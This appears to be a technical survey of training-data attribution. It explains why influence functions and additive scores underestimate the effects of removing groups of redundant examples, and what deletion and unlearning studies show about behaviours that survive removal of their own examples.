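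Das and Kempe observe that the greedy method often does very well on real data despite its weak guarantee, even when the variables are highly correlated. Suppressors also matter less when there is more noise. With an error variance of 100, y2 adds less than a millionth of a bit to what y1 provides. Tailor and colleagues' experimental results therefore remain valid without the claim of submodularity, but a developer who uses the method to find everything behind a prediction has no general guarantee that it will find sets of examples that are informative only together.

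### Estimating all four parts

Gain and loss each combine two parts of the decomposition. Separating them requires a measure of redundancy and a way to estimate it from data. Most estimators use the optimised measure of unique information, which involves a search over joint distributions. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that in brain recordings, the number of unknowns in this search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For Gaussian variables, they reduce this growth to quadratic. They tested their estimator with up to 128 dimensions for the target and for each of the two sources, and it was accurate on examples with known answers.

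The estimator searches only among Gaussian distributions, so in general it gives an upper bound on unique information rather than the exact amount. Small samples also bias the estimates. Venkatesh and colleagues' correction for this bias worked well in tests with ten dimensions, but they have no proof that it always does.

The method in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) does not require Gaussian variables, but its implementation handles only one-dimensional sources and targets. Pakman and colleagues used 3,000 samples to decompose the information in models of three neurons. Their estimate of unique information may be too high if the optimisation stops early.

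For more than two sources, Riedl and Rosas mention summaries such as the O-information, a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy among many variables. Using it avoids calculating the enormous number of separate parts, but like co-information, it does not measure how much redundancy and how much synergy there is.

No published work appears to apply a full PID estimator to training examples. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, use PID to describe input features. For each feature, they report its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy and how much of its information is redundant. Halder and colleagues decompose reasoning steps.

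Computation is one obstacle. If the sources are keep indicators, each sample requires a separate training run, so an estimator that needs 3,000 samples needs 3,000 trained models. Tailor and colleagues' Gaussian process avoids this, but for a single query a full decomposition would add nothing to the scores they already calculate, because the target is then a single normal variable and the optimised measure agrees with the minimum rule. A small subset nearly always provides less information than the rest of a large training set. When it does, the minimum rule makes R equal to the gain and S equal to the loss, and gives the subset no unique information, whatever it contains.

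A small subset can have unique information only if the target has several components, such as the model's outputs for many queries. Tailor and colleagues used 500 queries in their coreset experiment, about four times the largest number of dimensions on which Venkatesh and colleagues tested their estimator.

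## Influence functions and the effect of removing groups

Most attribution research measures changes in performance rather than amounts of information. The standard tool is the influence function, which uses a single trained model to estimate how a behaviour would change if a given example were removed from the training data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that most researchers score a group by adding up its members' scores. This sum leaves out all interactions between the members, and for a set of copies of the same example it can miss nine tenths of the effect of removing them.

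### Where additivity enters

Let θ be a model's parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) its loss on example i. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over N examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive the effect of removing a group S as follows.

1. Give each example in S an extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) + ε Σ_S ℓᵢ(θ), where Σ_S runs over the group. An ε of 0 gives the original model, and an ε of −1/N cancels the group's losses, which amounts to retraining without it.
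2. At the minimum θ(ε), the slope is zero in every direction, so (1/N) Σ gᵢ + ε Σ_S gᵢ = 0. Here gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. The result is (H + ε Σ_S Hᵢ) θ′(ε) + Σ_S gᵢ = 0, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of ℓᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature, and H is the average Hessian over the training set.
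4. Set ε to 0. The group's own curvature drops out, which leaves θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ Σ_S gᵢ.
5. Follow this slope in a straight line to ε = −1/N. The parameters shift by about (1/N) Σ_S uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ.
6. Multiply the shift by the gradient of the target f, the quantity of interest. The estimated change in f is (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ Σ_S uᵢ.

The result is a sum with one term per example, and the derivation loses interactions between examples in two places. Steps 4 and 5 calculate every example's shift with the same H, as if the rest of the group stayed in the training set. Step 6 treats the target as linear, so two identical shifts have exactly twice the effect of one.

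The target also needs a useful gradient. Correctness changes in jumps, so researchers use the loss or a smooth score instead. Even a smooth target can fail. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the target is the training loss itself, its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every example gets an influence score of zero.

Neural networks rarely meet the other assumptions, because their loss is not convex and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore interprets influence functions as estimates of how the finished model would change if it were trained a little further without the example, rather than what a model would learn if it never saw the example.

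### Ten copies of one example

Simple regression shows how much the sum can miss. Suppose k copies of a document put the mill on the north bank, coded as 1, and a model has a single parameter w, which is also its prediction. Training minimises

½ k(w − 1)² + ½ λw².

The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls w towards 0. The minimum is w = k/(k + λ).

With ten copies and λ = 1, w is 0.909. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.009, to 0.900. Removing all ten lowers it to zero, a drop a hundred times as large. Each removal has a larger effect than the one before, and removing the last copy lowers w by 0.5.

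The influence function assigns each copy an effect of λ/(k + λ)², or 0.0083. These add up to 0.083 for the group, which is 9 per cent of the true effect. Retraining without each copy in turn and adding up the exact leave-one-out effects gives 0.091, or 10 per cent, so better estimates for single examples barely help here.

Extra terms in the expansion help slowly. If we remove a fraction t of the weight of every copy, w falls by

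(1/11) × [(10/11)t + (10/11)²t² + (10/11)³t³ + …].

At t = 1, the first n terms capture 1 − (10/11)ⁿ of the group effect.

| Order of expansion | Share of the group effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 25 | 91% |

For m copies out of k, the share is 1 − (m/(k + λ))ⁿ, which does not depend on the size of the training set. If the ten copies sat among a million documents on other subjects, they would make up only about 0.001 per cent of the data, but the first-order estimate would still miss 91 per cent of the effect. The error depends on how much of the objective's curvature in w comes from the group. With λ = 100, the penalty supplies most of that curvature, and the first-order estimate captures 91 per cent of the effect.

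### Group effects in real datasets

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) expected and found large errors in influence estimates for groups of similar examples. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the data. Many groups consisted of examples with similar features or from the same class. The estimates were usually too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means the same order).

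To study the underestimation, Koh and colleagues used a more accurate estimate called a Newton step, which replaces H with the curvature of the examples remaining after the removal. It is exact for squared loss. In the ten-copies example, the curvature falls from 11 to 1, so the estimate rises elevenfold, from 0.083 to the correct 0.909. However, the Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group, and the estimate for a group is no longer the sum of the estimates for its examples.

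Koh and colleagues also constructed datasets in which the influence estimate and the Newton step give opposite signs for a group's effect. The good ordering in their experiments therefore depended on the data, and they could not explain it.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) offer an explanation in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. For regression models, the Newton step for a single example equals its influence divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for that same example. Dividing by 1 − h always increases the estimate. If most examples have similar leverage, the estimates all increase by a similar factor and stay in the same order. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the factor varied with how groups were chosen, and ordinary influence functions got the order wrong while the rescaled ones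 remained accurate.

The estimate for a group is still the sum of its rescaled scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that this sum stays close to the Newton step for the whole group, assuming that different examples affect nearly unrelated directions in the parameters. Copies violate this assumption as much as possible because they all affect the same direction. Each of the ten copies has a leverage of 1/11, so rescaling raises its score from 0.0083 to the exact 0.0091, but the sum is still only 10 per cent of the group effect. Their theorem covers the removal of at most five copies here.

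### Correcting the parameter shift

The two places where the derivation loses interactions have each led to a second-order correction. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improve the estimate of the parameter shift. When they reduce the weight of a group, they increase the weight of the remaining examples to keep the total constant. If the group makes up a fraction p of the data, this multiplies the first-order shift by 1/(1 − p). The second-order term is

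(p/(1 − p)) × (I − H⁻¹H_S) × first-order shift,

where I is the identity matrix and H_S is the group's average Hessian. The term vanishes if the group has the same average curvature as the whole dataset, and grows as the two diverge.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, this correction usually improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 40 per cent when the removed group was random and made up more than 36 per cent of the data. When the group came from a single class, the correlation improved by at least 15 per cent at every group size. For a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

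If the ten copies are the whole dataset, p is 1 and the formula is undefined. But a penalty with λ = 1 has the same effect as an eleventh document with label 0. If we count the penalty as a document, p is 10/11 and the factor 1/(1 − p) is 11. The first-order shift scaled by that factor is already exact, because all eleven documents have the same curvature. Hu and colleagues describe the second-order method for linear regression without the reweighting, which captures the 17 per cent shown in the table.

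### Correcting the target

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order shift and improve step 6. They replace the straight line for the target with a curve, which adds the term

(1/2N²) u_SᵀH_f u_S,

where u_S is the sum of the uᵢ in the group and H_f is the Hessian of the target. Multiplied out, the product u_SᵀH_f u_S is a sum over pairs of examples a and b, each of which contributes κ(a,b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b. A positive κ means that the two examples shift the model in directions that affect the target similarly.

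For logistic regression with two classes, κ has an explicit formula:

κ(a,b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) × similarity of the inputs.

Here y is an example's label, 0 or 1, and σ is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. The difference σ − y is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0, so for two similar inputs, κ is positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. Since the target is a loss, a positive κ means that removing both examples does more damage than the two separate removals combined, so the pair is redundant. A negative κ means the pair is complementary. On three image datasets, average κ was lowest between different classes with similar-looking images and highest within a single class. Butler and colleagues saw the same pattern in the interactions they extracted from retrained image classifiers.

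The rule depends only on whether two shifts point in the same direction. If a photograph appears twice, once with the right label and once with the wrong one, the shifts oppose each other and κ is negative. The rule then counts the pair as complementary, even though one example is mislabeled.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, small networks on clothing images and two regression datasets, and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination they removed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples that the model treated alike. Including the interaction term gave the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than first-order influence. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction as well either made little difference or lowered the correlation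 substantially. All the groups for a given dataset were the same size and came from the same procedure, so the test does not show whether the method would correctly rank a group of ten exact copies against a large and varied group.

The method still underestimates the effect of removing the ten copies. If the target is the prediction w, H_f is zero because the target is linear in w, and the estimate stays at 9 per cent of the true change. If the target is instead the loss ½(w − 1)² on a question about the mill, removing all ten copies raises it from 0.004 to 0.500. The first-order estimate of the increase is 0.0075 and the interaction term adds 0.0034, which together make 2.2 per cent of the true increase. The error comes from the estimated shift in w, which is 0.083 when the true shift is 0.909. With the true shift, the same formula would give the exact increase, because the loss is quadratic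 in w.

### Choosing data to add

Underestimating an effect matters less when the estimate is only used to rank candidates. Heo and colleagues used their estimate to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Their method builds the selection one example at a time, always adding the example with the best score. The score combines the example's own influence with a penalty for similarity to examples already chosen. The method selected 13,534 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. The table gives the fine-tuned model's scores, in per cent. The last column shows the best score from three other selection methods for each task.

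| Task | Random choice | Sum of influences | With interaction term | Best of three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
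| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

Selecting examples by their summed influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. The other influence method differs only in including an interaction term, so the difference between their results measures how much ignoring overlap hurts performance. In a smaller experiment with images of digits, the examples with the highest individual influence came from only a few classes, while those selected with the interaction term were about as varied as a random selection. The interaction term added only 0.07 GPU-hours of computation per task to the about 31 hours that both methods need.

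Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to combine the scores. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, and used the results to train an encoder that predicts how useful a subset is for a given query. The group's score is a weighted average of each member's similarity to the query, with more weight on closer matches. Ten copies of an example score the same as one, which avoids double-counting. But the score depends only on how each example relates to the query, not on how the examples relate to each other, so two copies of a document get the same score as two different documents that match the query equally well.

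### Masking

Statisticians had the same difficulty decades earlier when looking for outliers. One outlier masks another if the second stands out only after the first is removed. Duplicate training documents mask each other in this sense. *Outliagnostics* (2019) contrasts masking with swamping, where an observation looks like an outlier only because another one is present. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) simulates strong masking by placing ten influential observations close together in a dataset of 100. A measure that leaves out one observation at a time will probably miss many of them.

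Economists care about the effect of removing groups because a study's conclusion can depend on a few data points. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households from a trial of small loans reversed its conclusion. The paper studies when approximate methods miss this kind of fragility in linear regression.

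One of their theorems concerns two outliers that lie close together and far from all the other data. As the pair moves further away, the sum of the two leave-one-out effects on the slope tends to zero, whatever the effect of removing both. For example, suppose the other points have a slope of −1 and their squared x-values add up to 1,000, and that both outliers lie at x = y = 1,000. The slope for the full dataset is 0.999. Removing either outlier changes it by about 0.001, because the other still largely determines the slope, but removing both changes it by about 2.

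In one simulation, 1,000 points had a downward trend, but ten distant points made the overall slope positive, at 0.52. Dropping those ten changes the slope to −0.99. Two additive methods, one based on influence functions and the other on exact leave-one-out effects, both selected a mixture of ordinary and distant points and wrongly indicated that dropping any set of ten could not change the sign.

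An influence function can also miss a single outlier that no other points mask. An extreme enough point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its error almost disappears, and so does its influence score. Exact leave-one-out retraining finds such a point immediately. Huang and colleagues thus separate two faults that are easy to confuse. One is poor estimates for single examples, which can be corrected by accounting for leverage. The other is the assumption that effects add up, which remains a problem even after that correction.

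### Searching for the most influential group

A developer can measure the effect of removing a given group by retraining without it. Finding the group whose removal would change a behaviour most is much harder, because there are too many groups to try. The common shortcut is to score each example once and select those with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression even when every individual score is exact, and they describe two ways it can happen.

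Amplification occurs when a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. Removing all c copies of an example with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy. For ten copies and a leverage of 1/11, this gives the factor of 100 found above. Cancellation occurs when removing either of two examples alone moves the target in the same direction, but removing both moves it less than removing one of them.

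An adaptive search removes the most influential example, retrains the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. This deals with cancellation because an example whose removal has become counterproductive gets a worse score in the next round. Hu and colleagues prove that this works for groups of two, provided the most influential single example belongs to the most influential group. In their experiments on regression, classification and a small neural network, the adaptive search found more influential groups than the one-pass method at every group size tested.

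Because of amplification, a greedy search can still miss the best group even if it rescores the remaining examples after each removal. Suppose that, besides the ten copies, there are ten unrelated examples whose removal changes the target by 0.05 each, and that these effects add up. A search for the best ten examples starts with an unrelated one, since removing a single copy changes the target by only 0.009. That removal leaves the copies' scores unchanged, so the search chooses all ten unrelated examples, for a total of 0.5. It misses the ten copies, which would have given 0.909. The usual guarantee for greedy methods does not apply here, because each copy removed increases the effect of removing the next.

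Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, because an adaptive search with exact leave-one-out effects passed all their tests, on simulated and real data, and they could not find a realistic case in which it failed. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues only need to find some small group that would reverse a conclusion, whereas Hu and colleagues want the best one. Huang and colleagues' simulations also contain outliers, and removing one has a noticeable effect, which gives the search a starting point. But if a language model has learned a fact from many copies and any one of them is enough for it to answer correctly, the first removal may have no measurable effect.

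### Interactions that no pairwise term can represent

The ten copies also show the most that any pairwise method could capture of the group effect. If a developer retrained once without each copy and once without each pair, they would know every individual effect and pairwise interaction exactly. The ten individual effects add up to 0.091. Each of the 45 pairs has an interaction of 0.002, and together these add another 0.091, bringing the total to 20 per cent of the group effect. The interactions among the 120 groups of three add a further 0.091, and so does each higher order, up to the single interaction among all ten copies. Individual effects and interactions among up to n copies therefore account for exactly n tenths of the group effect.

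The limit is stricter for behaviours that are either present or absent. Write v(12) for the outcome with only the first two examples, and so on. Any score made up of individual and pairwise terms must satisfy

v(123) = v(12) + v(13) + v(23) − v(1) − v(2) − v(3) + v(none).

| Three examples | True v(123) | Value from the pairwise formula |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| All three are necessary | 1 | 0 |
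| The first alone, or the other two together | 1 | 2 |

In the first case, removing one or two of the examples changes nothing, so all the individual effects and pairwise interactions are zero when measured from the full training set. A pairwise method would therefore predict that removing all three has no effect, when it destroys the behaviour.

Comparing the score with a threshold would solve these three cases. For example, "at least one copy" is a sum that has to reach 1. But even a threshold on a pairwise score is not enough for an XOR of three examples. A Newton step includes interactions of every order when the loss is quadratic, but a developer has to already know which group to test.

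## Behaviours that remain after their own examples are deleted

Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting training examples. Several research groups have instead deleted the examples of a behaviour, retrained the model and found that much of the behaviour remained.

Suppose a developer deletes every document that states which bank the mill stands on, and the retrained model still answers correctly. The deleted documents then provide nothing about the answer that the rest of the data lacks. In PID terms, U1 + S is zero, so any information the documents provide on their own is redundant. The rest of the data might contain a reworded copy of the deleted statement, or other facts from which the model can infer the answer, such as where the church is. If the target is the answer, PID counts both as redundant, because it measures only the information a source provides about the target,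 not how the source provides it. The difference matters to the developer because a search for similar text would find the reworded copy but not the facts about the church.

The deleted documents may also have contributed nothing, for instance if the model answers "north" to every question about mills. To find out what supports the behaviour, the developer also has to delete the other documents suspected of supporting it and retrain again.

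### The deletion floor

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, study models that predict a property of a crystal from its composition and structure. Crystal databases contain many close relatives, because swapping one ion for a similar one often leaves the lattice intact. A model can therefore still predict a deleted crystal's property accurately. Polat and colleagues define the deletion floor as the expected loss on a deleted example after retraining without it, averaged over the randomness of training.

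A retained neighbour can keep the floor low. Let ε be the retrained model's largest error on the neighbour, ρ the distance between the two inputs, L the fastest rate at which predictions change with distance, and η the difference between the two labels. Then

|error on the deleted example| ≤ ε + Lρ + η.

Suppose a model predicts the heights of mills, one mill is deleted from its training data, and the nearest remaining mill is 0.3 metres taller. If the retrained model predicts the neighbour's height to within 0.1 metres, and its predictions for the two mills differ by at most 0.2 metres, its error on the deleted mill is at most 0.6 metres. The floor for squared error is then at most 0.36. A mill without close neighbours does not necessarily have a large error, since the model may still predict its height accurately.

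For ridge regression there is an exact formula. Let r be the error on the example before its deletion, and h its leverage. After deletion,

error = r/(1 − h),

and the floor is the square of this. (If the penalty depends on the number of examples, r and h have to come from a fit with the penalty that the retrained model will have.) For the ten copies of one example in the previous section, r and h are both 1/11 in size, so deleting one copy leaves an error of 0.1 and a floor of 0.01.

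The same quantities determine how far the prediction moves, which is rh/(1 − h) apart from a term for any change in the penalty. An example with an error of 0.01 and a leverage of 0.9 has an error of 0.1 after deletion, so its prediction moves by 0.09. An example with an error of 0.2 and a leverage of 0.1 has an error of 0.22 after deletion, but its prediction moves by only 0.02. After deletion, the model predicts the high-leverage example more accurately than the low-leverage one, even though its prediction moved further, so a low floor is not evidence that an example had no influence.

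To measure the effect of relatives, Polat and colleagues generated datasets with 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated points, labelled by a smooth function plus a little noise. They deleted one family member, refitted the model and divided the loss on the deleted point by the original model's test error. The median ratio was 0.326 when families had one member, which left no relatives, and 0.041 when they had two, which left one. Adding more relatives helped much less, and the median was still 0.020 with 16 members per family. Because all 90 families grew together, the dataset also grew from 250 points to 1,600, so some of the improvement may come from having more data overall. Isolated points in the same datasets had higher losses than family members throughout, which suggests that the relatives themselves also helped.

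They then fitted two ridge models to the formation energies of 44,344 real crystals, one with 2,048 features and the other with 8,192 features and a weaker penalty. For the same 200 deleted crystals, the median squared error after deletion was 0.0324 with the smaller model and 0.0118 with the larger one, but the median change in the prediction was three times as large with the larger model. For 104 of the 200 crystals, the larger model had both a lower error after deletion and a larger change in the prediction.

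Similarity alone predicted the floors only roughly. A score based on the neighbour bound had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the floors of the larger model. Polat and colleagues also retrained a neural network 200 times, leaving out one crystal each time. The loss was almost uncorrelated with the distance to the nearest retained crystal (0.04) and weakly correlated with the difference between the two crystals' energies (0.21). Distance in a general-purpose description of the data usually can't substitute for retraining.

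In the generated datasets, the relatives are redundant in the same way as the two travellers' reports about the mill. Each family member is a measurement of the same smooth function at nearly the same place, with its own independent error. The real crystals are a less clear case, because the retained relative is a different compound with its own energy. It is informative about the deleted one only because similar structures tend to have similar energies, and a model has to learn this regularity to use it. The two ridge models had the same retained crystals but different floors, which shows that a model can fail to use redundant information in its data. A high floor for one model therefore does not mean that the deleted record was irreplaceable.

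The floor also limits how much data removal can raise the loss on a deleted example. Some methods update a trained model directly, aiming for nearly the same distribution of models as retraining would produce. If no probability differs between the two distributions by more than a factor of e^ε, the expected loss on the deleted example cannot exceed e^ε times the floor. For a loss between 0 and 1, raising it from a floor of 0.1 to 0.5 would require some probabilities to differ by a factor of at least five. A developer who wants the model to get the deleted example wrong therefore needs capability removal rather than data removal. Before any deletion, the smaller crystal model's median loss on the crystals later deleted was already 0.93 times the floor, so accuracy on a deleted record is poor evidence that the deletion failed.

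### Passages that a retrained model still completes

Verbatim text allows a stricter test, because a model either reproduces a passage word for word or doesn't. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. The largest model did so for 175,813 passages. The researchers then deleted these passages from the training data, retrained the model from scratch and tested it again on the same passages.

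They repeated this with four definitions of a match. Under the narrowest, they deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens, while under the broadest they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of five tokens with any of the passages. The table gives the percentage of passages that each retrained model still completed.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of corpus deleted | Smallest model | 774 million parameters | 1.6 billion | 2.8 billion |
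|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 0.05% | 47.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A model trained without exact copies of the passages could still recite about 40 per cent of them, and one trained on the most strictly filtered data could recite about 1 per cent. The 40 per cent applies to passages that the original model could recite, which tend to occur many times in the data, so the share would probably be lower for information that appears on only one page. The strictest filter also deleted nearly a third of the corpus, so the model may have failed to recite some passages because it had less text to learn from in general.

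Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text resembling a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived the deletion of exact copies because other pages quote it with a missing comma or an omitted phrase. Many other survivors were templates, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph in which only the surname changes. These near-duplicates are redundant with the deleted passages in the simplest sense, because they contain almost the same words.

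The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, the days of the week with their dates, or "Part 4, Part 5, Part 6". Deleting such a passage removes almost no information, because anyone who knows the convention can predict how it continues. The model can learn the convention from a huge number of other lists, which are redundant with one another in teaching it, even if their contents differ.

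One text the model still produced after the strictest filter was a list of US presidents with their terms in office. No counting rule produces those names and dates, so the model presumably learned them from other text that gave them in a different form. This is closer to the case where the model works out the mill's bank from other facts, although here it may only have needed to put remembered facts into a familiar format.

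To distinguish general patterns from memorised text, the researchers also tested other models on the survivors, including one trained on a separate part of the same web corpus. These models could complete a larger share of the survivors when the filter was stricter. This supports the idea that the remaining survivors are general patterns, but not conclusively, because texts such as the Sixth Amendment can appear in both parts of the corpus.

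### How much a near-duplicate counts

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that near-duplicates can preserve a passage, but not how much each one contributes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, using artificial 100-token passages called canaries. They further trained a language model on data that included a canary and several altered copies of it, then tested how reliably an attacker could tell from the model's output probabilities whether the canary had been in the data. They compared the result with training on exact copies to calculate how many exact copies one altered copy is worth.

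| Alteration | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the data | 0.48 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover several models, and the other results are for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The number of tokens the copies had in common mattered most. Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives that preserved the meaning helped only slightly more than replacing them at random. A paraphrase may therefore be redundant with a passage for answering questions about a fact, but do little to help the model reproduce the passage verbatim.

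Near-duplicates are also common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a large training corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 copies with up to 10 per cent of the tokens edited. If each of these counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy and the contributions added up, deleting all 1,000 exact copies would leave the equivalent of at least 1,800. This is a rough calculation, since the contributions may not add up at that scale.

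The original canary was always in the training data, so these experiments do not test whether altered copies could replace it. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 altered versions of recent texts, without ever including the original. The texts were about 250 tokens long, and the models were very unlikely to have seen them before. Even when half the tokens in each version were random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the text exactly. Short excerpts surrounded by random tokens worked much less well, and the models mostly failed when the excerpts were 25 tokens long.

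The altered versions are only partly redundant with each other. If each token is genuine with probability one half, two versions share about a quarter of the genuine tokens, and each contains another quarter that the other lacks. Identifying which tokens are genuine requires comparing versions, because the genuine token recurs in the same position while the random ones vary. Together, the versions are redundant with the original text, but relative to each other they also contain unique and synergistic information.

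### Low influence and high memorisation

Near-duplicates make each copy look less important on its own than it is as part of the group. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this by fine-tuning GPT-Neo 1,000 times on random subsets drawn from 1,500 question-answer pairs, including each pair independently with probability one half. The full set contained 1,000 unique pairs and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, each group made up of an original answer and four copies with one token replaced.

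A record's self-influence is how much lower its loss is, on average, in models trained on it than in models that were not. Unlike the leave-one-out effect, which is measured with all the other records present, self-influence is measured with each other record present only half the time.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
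| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, yet the model's reproductions of their answers had about five times the similarity score. A privacy audit based only on self-influence would therefore rank the records that are easiest to extract as the safest.

If any one of five copies were enough, a copy would matter only when the other four were absent. They are all absent in one subset in 16, so a copy's self-influence would be about 6 per cent of a unique record's. The measured value is 35 per cent, so the near-duplicates only partly replace each other. Each additional copy still lowers the loss, and each altered copy has a token that the model cannot learn from the others.

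The last row of the table suggests a way to detect this kind of overlap. A passage is probably unique if one record influences it much more than any other does, while several records with similar influence may be near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues tested the idea on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. They looked for images that had substantial influence on themselves and were influenced almost equally by another image. In the six clearest cases, the other image was visibly a near-duplicate. In one of these pairs, an image's influence on itself was 0.6680, and the other image's influence on it was 0.6681.

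### A grammatical construction without examples

"A beautiful five days" is grammatical English, although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a language model could learn this construction without seeing it. They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They then removed the 2,448 sentences that contained the construction, 0.02 per cent of the total, and trained further models, repeating other sentences to keep the amount of training text constant.

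The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that were not in the training data. A model passed an item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four incorrect versions, which had the wrong word order or lacked the article, the adjective or the numeral. Models trained on the whole corpus passed 70 per cent of items, and those trained without the construction passed 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which would be right if the four comparisons were independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would pass 20 per cent of items, which is still well below 47 per cent.

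The search may have missed some examples, but even about 300 missed examples would be unlikely to explain the 47 per cent. In a final check by hand, the search found 17 of 18 examples, and the other one seemed to contain a typing error. The researchers also tested what a few stray examples could teach by replacing 300 of the 2,448 examples with an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days", and leaving the others in the corpus. The models learned the ungrammatical order no better than before.

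They also replaced all the examples with versions in this ungrammatical order. The resulting models passed 37 per cent of the tests of that order, which they had seen, and about 43 per cent of the tests of the correct English order, which they had not seen. The rest of the corpus therefore favours the correct order even when the direct examples favour another one.

To find the source of this support, Misra and Mahowald deleted related constructions as well. They measured how probable the models found the correct phrases, compared with what the frequency of each word alone would predict. In models that had seen no direct examples, three deletions had a large effect:

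- phrases such as "a few days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun
- these phrases together with sentences such as "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural amount as singular
- enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives directly after "a" or "an"

Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look most like the missing construction. Deleting random text, in the same amount as the largest of these experiments, also did little, so the smaller amount of data alone doesn't explain the effects. Here too, a developer who searched for the closest matches would have deleted the wrong text.

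Deleting the related constructions did less damage when the direct examples remained in the corpus. The two kinds of evidence therefore partly replace each other, which is a negative interaction. But each helps whether or not the other is present, so the sign of the interaction could change on a different scale. Both provide the same information about whether the phrase is acceptable, but their content differs. "A few days" contains neither an adjective nor a specific number, and "five miles is a long way" has no article before the numeral, so the model has to generalise from them. The related constructions might also support the behaviour only in combination, but the experiment can't show this without a full set of runs with and without each kind.

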